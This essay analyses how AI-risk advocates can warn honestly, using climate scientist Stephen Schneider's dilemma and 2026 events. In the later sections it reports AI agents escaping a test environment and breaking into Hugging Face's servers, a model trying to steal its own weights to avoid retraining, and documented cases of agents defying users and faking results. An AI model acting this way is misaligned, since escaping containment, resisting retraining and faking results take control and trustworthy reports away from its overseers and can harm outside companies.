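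One of the drafters took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong. The drafter thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have become law. Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would protect established technology companies from newcomers. Soares thought these remarks showed that politicians had no idea the bill was about extinction. He thinks its mildness made them suspicious, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports.

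Neither quoted remark mentions SB 1047, and Cruz and Vance had no vote on it in Sacramento. Soares concedes a more basic weakness, that the veto "didn't actually discriminate" between his view and the drafter's, since each could fit it to what they already believed. The drafter thought a fairly mild bill could fail for asking too much, and Soares thought it could fail for not explaining why it asked for anything. Testing the two views would have required seeing how both a weaker bill and a blunter one fared before the same governor.

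In the discussion that followed, a critic said a stronger bill would have been less likely to pass, because opponents could have attacked it more easily and fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He asked who would have switched to supporting it, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against the weaker version surely would not have. Soares said he had wanted a different bill, built around the extinction threat, rather than the same one with extra restrictions. He remembered telling the drafters that such a bill would be less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation, though he warned that hindsight might have distorted his memory.

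If Soares remembers correctly, he and the drafter also disagreed about the bill's purpose. The drafter wanted it to become law, while Soares was willing to lose the vote if politicians came away understanding the danger. Schneider's word "effective" is ambiguous in the same way, since a scientist can be effective at passing a measure this year or at informing people who will vote on later ones.

The drafter later said the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" his or her model of what people would accept, but added that courage working in 2025 didn't mean it would have worked in 2023. The critic thought attitudes had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares gave more credit to people who had spent two years speaking bluntly to Congress. Climate scientists got a hearing during the drought in the summer of 1988 after years of warnings, and it is similarly hard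 to tell how much the warnings had contributed.

### The case for restraint

Seth Herd, commenting on Leahy and Alfour's essay, defended restraint but not deception. He wrote that most serious people in AI safety think humanity should shut down AGI work but can't. They fear that a failed attempt could make extinction more likely, for instance by pushing research underground or into countries with looser rules, so they don't know what to advocate. He agreed that they should say "obviously we should just not do it" somewhere, but warned that "you don't get many words when speaking publicly", so he doubted it should be their main point.

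Herd faces the same time limit as Schneider in a twenty-second spot, except that the alarming statement is what may not fit. His position is reasonable as long as that statement appears where listeners will notice it. Soares would answer that an advocate with time for one sentence should use it to name the danger that worries her most.

Another commenter, comparing AI with climate, thought that scientists had helped their cause by saying climate change was a real risk, and that pressure on them to endorse remedies such as shrinking the economy had hurt it. He offered no evidence for this. The experiments with the fictional Dr. Wilson give him limited support, since Wilson lost credibility over his proposals on nuclear plants and compulsory flu shots but not over most of his others. The results are also consistent with an AI researcher stating her odds of catastrophe plainly and declining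 to endorse a particular law.

Amodei gave a fuller defense in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought this had made a political backlash inevitable. He objected to the claim that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, because "in practice this attitude simply leads to backlash". He wanted people to "advocate for limited rules while we learn" whether the evidence supports stronger ones.

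Amodei was combining two different reasons for restraint. Someone who recommends limited rules because the evidence doesn't yet justify drastic action is saying what she thinks, while someone who believes drastic action is justified but fears a backlash is holding back her real view. Amodei clearly meant the first, because he wrote that many of his concerns might turn out to be moot and that strong rules would need stronger evidence of imminent danger. But someone who already had strong evidence could fear a backlash just as much, and that fear could keep her quiet for too long.

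Amodei's claim about the backlash is as hard to test as Curry's claim that activist scientists provoked climate skepticism. Politicians might have turned toward AI's opportunities because of competition with China or the money involved. Amodei also had a business reason to be moderate, since drastic rules would restrict his own company. He may still be right, but his moderation isn't evidence that moderation is correct.

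Softening a warning can badly damage trust later. One commenter imagined an AI causing destruction on the scale of the September 11 attacks. Advocates then say they had expected something like it, and government officials ask why nobody told them. Officials who learned that their advisers had softened the warning would have good reason to distrust the next one.

### Borrowed scares

An advocate who fears extinction can also get attention by supporting a smaller AI scare that is in the news. Suppose a story is spreading that chatbots are about to cause mass blackouts, and she thinks the evidence is poor. If she endorses it, she may gain allies for regulation she already thinks is necessary. The falsehood seems minor to her next to the danger she is trying to prevent.

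The usual objection is that she will lose credibility. If she endorses ten scares and only two prove real, a careful listener will learn that her endorsement means a one-in-five chance. When she later gives a sincere warning with 90 percent confidence, he will have reason to treat it like the others. But the risk of losing credibility gives her a motive to be honest only where people keep track of her warnings, which they often don't do.

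A better reason for honesty is that listeners know things the advocate doesn't. If she reports the evidence that actually convinced her, they can combine it with their own. Suppose an engineer starts with odds of 1 to 10 that AI could disable a power grid, or about 9 percent. The advocate's evidence is twice as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, and something he knows about the grid is three times as likely. He multiplies his odds by two and by three to get 6 to 10, or about 38 percent. If she exaggerates so that her evidence seems ten times as likely, he ends up at 30 to 10, or 75 percent. He can't correct the error, because he doesn't know how much she exaggerated. He may then spend money on protecting the grid when spending it elsewhere would have protected people better.

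Advocates also depend on honest reporting, because they use other people's research and testimony to work out which danger deserves the most attention. If those people shaped their reports to produce the best reaction, advocates would be basing their own priorities on propaganda.

Advocates who warn about one danger in place of another can overstate the first and understate the second. In the thread beneath the 2023 essay, Eli Tyre said that many people working on AI policy promote regulation by talking about AI-designed bioweapons. He thought most of them considered bioweapons a real risk but left out beliefs that would sound too extreme. A legislator who hears only about bioweapons might decide that laboratories should screen orders for dangerous DNA. That could be a good law, but it would do little about an AI system escaping human control. The advocate would have led him to the wrong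 remedy without saying anything false. Other advocates think bioweapons are the most urgent problem, and the same speech from them would be candid.

People who warn about AI can also be tempted to sound too certain, although this is hard for others to detect. Someone who sincerely thinks disaster is 95 percent likely would be understating her view if she said "we just don't know". She can give her own number and add that other experts give much lower ones. Mentioning the disagreement needn't weaken her warning, because experts who can't agree whether a technology has a 1 percent or a 90 percent chance of killing everyone haven't shown that it is safe. One commenter on Soares's essay rejected the claim in the title of Soares's book but agreed that people should speak without embarrassment. He suggested that they find a position they do believe, such as that the threat is real and society is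 doing too little about it.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity research got out of their controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* reports that the agents gained access to dozens of servers and coordinated through an improvised messaging system. Advocates now had an event to point to, much as climate scientists had the drought. Because investigators could trace what the agents did, the incident was better evidence for the advocates' concern than one hot summer is for global warming, though it didn't establish the odds of extinction.

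In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that future systems could "acquire real power and resources". According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic CEO warns AI race is moving faster than humanity can control* (2026), he also said that some people in the industry share such fears but express them more cautiously in public. This resembles Leahy and Alfour's charge, but Coxon had worked inside a leading company. Outsiders can't easily check his claim, and a person who resigns in protest may overestimate how many colleagues agree with him.

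The same week, Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In 2023 he had said that slowing AI down would probably require clearer evidence of risk. He may have used stronger language in 2026 because he thought such evidence had arrived, and the change doesn't show that he had been hiding anything earlier.

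On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Two developments had changed his mind. The first was that since about that summer, AI had been helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He admitted that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he thought a more capable group of agents that was equally out of line with its developers' intentions could have done catastrophic harm. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely.

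In January he had said that stronger action would depend on stronger evidence, and in September he described the evidence and asked for stronger action. A defender of restraint can say this is how restraint is supposed to work. Critics can reply that his own company had spent those months advancing the technology. He also still thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Leahy and Alfour would dispute that reasoning, but he gave it openly.

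The botnet warning lost some of its conditions as it spread. Amodei's forecast was about agents as badly misaligned as those in the July attack. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* kept this condition, writing of "sufficiently powerful misaligned agents". Nairametrics dropped it and wrote only of a "swarm" of autonomous agents, although it also softened "the entire internet" to large parts of the internet. Even the original forecast will be hard to score in September 2027, because Amodei said what agents could be capable of but gave no probability that they would do it.

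Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed about pacing the development of frontier AI. Listeners had reason to be wary of both him and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, since a company can profit by exaggerating its product's power or by minimizing its dangers. Amodei acknowledged that people had responded to his earlier warnings by accusing him of hype, "doomerism" and wanting rules that would favor Anthropic.

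Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, had left Google in 2023 and could speak more freely. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists him among the speakers for a bipartisan session on September 16, with the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Asked at the Capitol briefing how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act Before AI Becomes*, 2026). He told reporters afterwards that AI would get out of control "unless we do something", and he called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl".

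Hinton's answer was short enough for television and expressed doubt by beginning with "maybe", but it was easy to misunderstand. He was estimating how long Congress had to put safeguards in place, and someone who hears only "a year" may think he predicted a catastrophe by September 2027. He did not say how likely safeguards adopted later were to fail. The comparison with Chernobyl, a nuclear accident that killed people, is the kind of dramatic simplification that Schneider described. The word "little" qualifies it, but a break-in that hurt nobody resembles Chernobyl mainly as a warning about what a larger failure could do.

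The news coverage soon turned to extinction. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, told television audiences that people in the industry thought AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios That Researchers Say Could Put Humanity* (2026) reports that by September 23 the executives' calls for a slowdown had intensified the debate over whether such scenarios were plausible. Congress had begun to consider measures that would have sounded extreme a few years earlier. Sanders proposed banning superintelligence and temporarily halting advanced AI development, and two House members, one from each party, proposed requiring companies to be able to shut dangerous systems down. Plain speech could explain this change, as Soares might argue, or the growing power of AI could, as his critic might. The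 attack in July gives the critic's explanation more support than it had in 2025, but blunt advocates may have prepared politicians to see the attack as a warning.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first, but said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. He also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

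Schneider's point about the climatic dice was that people were changing the faces, so his dice had never been fixed in that way. Amodei's objection is a good reason not to quote a single probability of doom, but an advocate can meet it by giving two, one for the present course and one for the course she recommends. Amodei gave neither. He wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", but readers had to guess how small he meant, and how large he thought the risks would be if companies and governments chose badly.

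## What can AI risk advocates learn from the episode, and where does the comparison fail?

Schneider's critics had to cut or alter his words to make him seem to recommend dishonesty. Critics of AI risk advocates have had less need to do this, because many advocates discuss their tactics in public, and some of the most damaging quotations are accurate.

### Testing the message

The Campaign for AI Safety wanted a moratorium on making AI more capable. In an update on the forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, an organizer named Nik reported that the campaign had $2,073.24. Nik was spending the month on "message testing" for a handbook about communicating the risk of extinction. This included "testing narratives that can convince people" of the need for a moratorium, and readers could add narratives of their own.

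The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt called this sort of work an "AI panic campaign". She said that groups tailored their wording by age, gender and politics after finding that "dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" on Democrats. The newsletter Ben's Bites summarized her charge and cautioned readers that the summary reflected her point of view. She was right that advocates test messages, since the campaign said so itself, but she was inferring that they want to cause panic. Charities and health departments test their wording too, and someone who expects AI to be both dangerous and superintelligent can honestly use either phrase.

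The way advocates score these tests deserves more criticism than the testing itself. The Existential Risk Observatory asked people to rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10 before and after they saw a news item, following up an earlier study of American and Dutch audiences by Alexia Georgiadis (*Paper Summary*). Suppose a group tests one message that conveys a 10 percent risk and another that makes the same risk sound like 50 percent. The exaggerated message will probably raise concern more, so the group will adopt it, even though nobody intended to deceive people. The group could avoid this by also asking people what probability they think the speaker has in mind, and rejecting messages that produce answers far from the speaker's actual estimate.

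Testing can also lead advocates to emphasize a different danger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argued that talk of extinction had not produced sustained mobilization, and that people worry more about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, similarly advises emphasizing nearer harms, and cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent of people worried about job losses and 27 percent about rogue AI. An advocate who worries mainly about jobs can follow this advice honestly, but one who worries mainly about extinction would be making the substitution that Soares complained about. The most widely seen warning of 2026 was about extinction, which weakens the claim about mobilization, though it's too early to say whether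 the interest will last.

Some groups pay presenters to spread their message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Control AI sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular science channel, that drew 1.8 million views. Opponents do this too. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread warnings about Chinese AI from Build American AI, a group tied to an industry-funded political committee. Viewers need to know who paid for a claim, even though payment doesn't make it false.

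### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Another charge is that talk of extinction helps AI companies avoid rules on the harm they do now. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in 1953 and agreed to demand more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the reverse and advertise a future danger so large that present ones look minor.

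Kayser-Bril's evidence is a sequence of events. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, a law covering problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, had repeated words about extinction from a letter that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. She then praised the industry's voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the Act. This suggests that the companies benefited, but not that they planned it. Kayser-Bril imagines a secret meeting like the cigarette makers' but says it is more likely that executives simply noticed the power of the story and used it.

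The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 revived the charge. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called OpenAI's disclosure "primarily a public-relations story" in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. He thought OpenAI had been presenting its technology as dangerous since 2019, when it announced its GPT-2 model, to suggest that the technology was powerful and worth investing in. The article went further and accused OpenAI of stressing "apocalyptic danger", although it also reported that the danger OpenAI named in 2019 was mass disinformation. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing", as reported in The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). But she thought the marketing made the incident look less serious than it was. Heidy Khlaaf, a former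 OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thought that saying models went "rogue" both excused OpenAI's poor engineering and advertised its product.

These critics have a point about the wording, but the attack still happened. Platformer replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models and hadn't noticed for several days, and that law enforcement had become involved. It compared the marketing theory to the claim that climate scientists are "in it for the money". That comparison is too generous to OpenAI, which sells the models whose power it describes, while university climate scientists don't sell what they warn about. An expert quoted by Live Science put it better, saying that such incentives don't make the findings untrue but that people should separate the technical evidence from the marketing.

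A better test of the theory that AI companies spread fear for profit is whether they behave as it predicts. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi says the companies discourage their own staff from discussing extinction, mostly through cultural pressure, and that people who want to speak often resign first. A company that wanted to spread fear would have little reason to do this. If Zvi is right, this pressure is evidence against a deliberate campaign, though executives might prefer to do the warning themselves.

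Other critics blame effective altruists. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says groups tied to the movement belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a "premeditated effort" that exploited the July attack. It describes shared donors, former jobs and, in one case, a forum account that an activist had held since 2015. These ties show that many advocates know and fund one another, but not that anyone had a plan before the attack or said something they didn't believe.

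### Did advocates cry wolf?

Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said on a panel that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world. A defender of the advocates then asked on Twitter for any specific forecast of an AI catastrophe that had already proved wrong, and received none. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, so the lack of examples doesn't prove that none exist, but people who make the accusation ought to be able to name one.

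The replies included some rules that look too strict in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed heavy safeguards for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, a level that models already in public use had probably passed. Proposing so low a threshold was a mistake that made later warnings easier to dismiss, though it wasn't a failed forecast, because a rule can guard against a harm without predicting it.

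Critics have also accused Hinton of crying wolf. In 2023 he expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say he was wrong until 2043. A warning that gives a probability can also be correct even if the disaster never happens. If advocates warn of ten unrelated disasters and correctly give each a 10 percent chance, there is about a 35 percent chance that none of them will happen. A critic could then count ten false alarms, and only advocates who had stated their odds at the time could rebut the charge.

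### How friends and opponents reused the words

Control AI's truck showed that an accurate quotation can be unfair because of its context. In the discussion beneath the essay by Leahy and Alfour, nobody disputed that Paul Christiano had given the probabilities in the video. But the back of the truck read "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control", and Christiano was closely associated with responsible scaling policies. The campaign was using his fears to attack a remedy he favored. Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, thought the campaign should have asked Christiano's permission, while others thought it was simply citing an expert.

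The quotation was fair as evidence that a leading researcher was worried, but less fair as part of an attack on scaling policies, because passers-by might have assumed he agreed with the slogan. His figures for an AI takeover and for doom overall also described different events, and most people would probably remember only the larger number. The campaign was anonymous at first, so the public couldn't tell who had chosen the quotations.

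Supporters can also leave out context. After an experiment in which an AI model sometimes tried to escape being retrained, an account that posts memes about AI danger announced that Anthropic had caught the model trying to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It didn't mention that the researchers had set up the situation. One of them complained that the post implied an escape in the wild. A reader checked and replied that the post didn't use that phrase and had quoted the researcher's own post. Both were partly right, because the post's words were true but many people would misunderstand them without the missing context.

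Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 gave critics a more damaging quotation. The day after he posted his warning, Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with "any third parties" on his whistleblowing. He answered, "Not at all." The news site Pirate Wires later obtained an email, sent that same day, in which a communications firm tried to book him for an interview, and two unnamed people said the firm was working with him. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) quoted the exchange with Baier in full. Coxon told the *Washington Post* that he hadn't worked with any organization to promote the announcement before he posted it. That may be true, but it is a narrower claim than the one he made to Baier. If the firm was already helping him when he spoke to Baier, his answer was false or at least misleading.

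None of this bears on whether AI is dangerous, and Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* says that the Pirate Wires report didn't challenge Coxon's claims about risk. But the article slightly altered those claims. Coxon had written that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends, and the article described this as his own warning that AI could do so. He may well agree with the developers, but his statement was about their beliefs, and readers could have checked it by asking them.

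The nearest parallel to Simon's invented words is an account on X called "John Doomer". According to Obsolete, the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, connected the account to Build American AI. The account posted that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away, and it answered one warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, people funded by the industry were helping to produce the extremism that their side complained about, and real advocates could not have prevented this by wording their own warnings carefully.

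### The drought and the break-in

In 2022 the researcher Evan Hubinger said in a talk that an AI system that believed it could kill people would probably do so, and few people noticed. In September 2026, by then leading a team at Anthropic, he estimated in a post that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 percent. The post got tens of millions of views, according to Reporter.gr's *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;*, which drew on the *Washington Post*. Fortune (2026) likewise observed that earlier warnings and resignations had never had the effect of Coxon's. Climate scientists had a similar experience in 1988.

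The news coverage was similar too. *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face* (Cluley, 2026) quotes the headline "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation." The computer scientist Cal Newport collected other examples, including an Associated Press joke that the director of *The Terminator* had warned everyone. A month later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a much more detailed account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done.

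Two popular retellings of the attack erred in opposite directions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that a series of "secret AI civilizations" had arisen at OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reported that the neuroscientist Anil Seth called Patel's account "dangerously misleading" because it described software as having feelings and dying, and drew attention away from OpenAI's poor containment. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, objected to the panic but wrote that the agents had coordinated as instructed.

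| Claim about the attack | What METR reported |
|---|---|
| Humanity has lost control of AI (headline quoted by Cluley) | About 700 agents attacked one company; METR didn't study whether people can control AI in general |
| The model broke out to find the answer to a test problem (Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, in The National) | The agents' main aim at Hugging Face was to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers |
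| The agents formed civilizations (Patel) | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and some assigned work to others |
| The agents coordinated as instructed (Higgins) | OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another |

METR's report also has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools that they called often unreliable. OpenAI could remove anything from the report that it hadn't already made public. The investigators also admitted that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in had affected some decisions about the text. Higgins points out that they didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards. A researcher told Scientific American that the test appeared to be neither well isolated nor well monitored.

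An advocate who had based her case on stolen answers would have had to correct it in August. She would also have been open to criticism if she hadn't mentioned that OpenAI had told the models to act like hackers. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the instruction to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists several such caveats, then argues that they miss the point because nobody had told the models to attack another company. Stating the caveats first makes the argument hard to undermine, because readers already know them when a critic brings them up.

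Even an accurate account of the attack is only weak evidence about extinction. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent. She thinks an incident like this one would have a 90 percent chance of occurring first if a catastrophe were coming, and a 60 percent chance if it weren't, because engineers make mistakes either way. After the attack, her estimate should rise only to about 14 percent. These numbers are invented, and someone who had thought such incidents almost impossible unless a catastrophe was coming should raise her estimate far more. But only extreme assumptions would justify moving from indifference to near certainty because of the attack.

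Schneider worried that a cold summer would follow the hot one, but what emerged after the attack made OpenAI look worse. *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes* (Marcus, 2026) reports that by late September the company had notified "dozens of third parties" that its models might have bypassed their security or disrupted their services, which is hard to see as advertising. The Decoder reported that METR had also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. An advocate who cites all of these cases doesn't depend on the details of any one, but she can't calculate a rate from them because nobody has published how many times agents ran without incident.

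Quiet years may follow too. If an attack this serious had a one-in-three chance of happening each year, there would be about a 44 percent chance of two years passing without one. An advocate would do well to concede this now, because in 2028 it would sound like an excuse. *Notes from the other existential risk* also warns against expecting much from a crisis. It says that disasters such as Hurricane Sandy and the Pakistan floods of 2022 brought shock, then rival explanations, then silence, and that AI safety has plenty of policy ideas but no broad movement to keep up the pressure.

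### One belief in four statements

A hypothetical advocate believes there is a 10 percent chance that people will permanently lose control of AI within twenty years. She writes four short statements, and a hostile reader keeps one sentence from each.

| Version | Full statement | Sentence kept | What a hostile reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | "We are going to lose control of AI. The companies know it and are racing anyway." | "We are going to lose control of AI." | Call her a false prophet each year it doesn't happen |
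| Softened | "Advanced AI raises some long-term questions. Companies should publish their safety tests." | "Advanced AI raises some long-term questions." | Say that even campaigners aren't very worried |
| Bare number | "I put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent. We need rules now." | "I put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent." | Ask where the number came from, and what "catastrophe" means |
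| Number with its basis | "Because AI agents have already broken out of their tests and nobody has shown how to control much stronger ones, I'd put the chance of losing control of AI for good within twenty years at one in ten. Other experts say much less or much more." | The first sentence | Dispute her reasons |

The advocate can't claim she was misquoted, because the reader hasn't changed a word of her inflated or softened statement. If he later learns that her real estimate is 10 percent, he can accuse her of exaggerating in the inflated statement and of concealing her view in the softened one. Restoring the missing sentence wouldn't answer either accusation.

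The bare number is honest, and Hubinger's post suggests that such a number can spread widely, at least when an Anthropic researcher states it in a week when many people are talking about AI. But a hostile reader can say that the advocate made it up, or announce that a leading alarmist thinks AI will probably be fine. She does think that, so she should be ready to explain why a 10 percent chance is still far too high.

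The last version takes about eighteen seconds to say and the sentence he keeps takes about fifteen, so either would fit in Schneider's twenty-second spot. The version works because it puts the odds, the deadline and the reasons in one sentence. A reader who wants to remove any of them has to cut words from inside that sentence, and careful publications mark such cuts. He can still argue that today's agents are a poor guide to stronger ones, but then he is debating the evidence. If he quotes only the second sentence to show that experts disagree, he is right that they do, and she has lost nothing by saying so first.

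Her sentence is duller as a result, and a producer might pass over it in favor of the inflated one. Schneider's closing sentence would also have been safer if he had put the hope of being both effective and honest in the same sentence as the balance between them, although no wording can stop an opponent from adding words to a sentence.

### Where the comparison fails

Hausfather and colleagues could score climate models against recorded temperatures. Forecasts of human extinction can hardly be scored this way. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years, and another gives it 1 percent. If humanity survives, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a 90 percent chance and the second 99 percent. An onlooker who had trusted them equally should then favor the second by only about 52 to 48. Survival would count heavily against a third forecaster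 who had said 90 percent, but if AI did kill everyone, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

Advocates can make themselves more accountable through short-term forecasts, such as what AI will be able to do next year. Reporter.gr quotes Nathan Lambert, a former researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who had not taken seriously Amodei's prediction that AI would take over programmers' work but now leaves his own coding to AI. Lambert adds that being right about recent trends doesn't mean that more speculative predictions will come true. Climate science has the same problem to a lesser degree, since a model that predicts temperature correctly can still be wrong about harvests.

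Advocates need to be similarly careful with deadlines. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, many people came to treat 1.5 °C of warming as a cliff edge, though the science never supported this. When warming exceeded that level in 2024, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. Anyone who tells the public that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade" should also say what they will conclude if this hasn't happened by 2030.

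AI experts also disagree far more widely than climate scientists do, so an advocate can't say "experts think" and then give a figure. In 1988 Schneider could ask reporters to distinguish what climate researchers broadly accepted from what they considered speculative. AI risk advocates can ask for this too, but less about AI risk is broadly accepted. They can say that AI agents sometimes do serious things their developers never intended, and give the odds of extinction as their own judgment.

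Some of the people warning about AI also sell it, which has no real counterpart in Schneider's case. The public learns little from an AI company's warning if the company would have issued it whether or not the danger was real. A warning is more informative if the speaker loses something by giving it. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, though RedState notes that he still owned shares in OpenAI. AI companies also control much of the evidence. Anyone can look up the temperature record, but METR could study the July attack only because OpenAI gave it access. Advocates therefore have a reason to demand outside access to evidence, which Schneider's colleagues did not have to do.

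The double ethical bind is easier to escape for AI risk advocates than for climate advocates. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so advocates can accomplish a good deal by talking to a few hundred officials and executives. Zvi quotes Soares describing a September 2026 meeting in Washington that was supposed to be with one representative, but about six came and asked questions such as "How much time do we have?" An advocate in a meeting like that has far more time than a twenty-second television appearance allows, so the format doesn't excuse leaving out her doubts.

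Apparently nobody has drawn lessons for AI risk advocates from Schneider by name. *Notes from the other existential risk* comes closest, offering them five lessons from the climate movement, including one on persuasion, but it doesn't mention him. Its author regrets that climate campaigners relied too heavily on fear, mainly because it produced denial and helplessness. Schneider would also have asked whether the frightening statements were honest.
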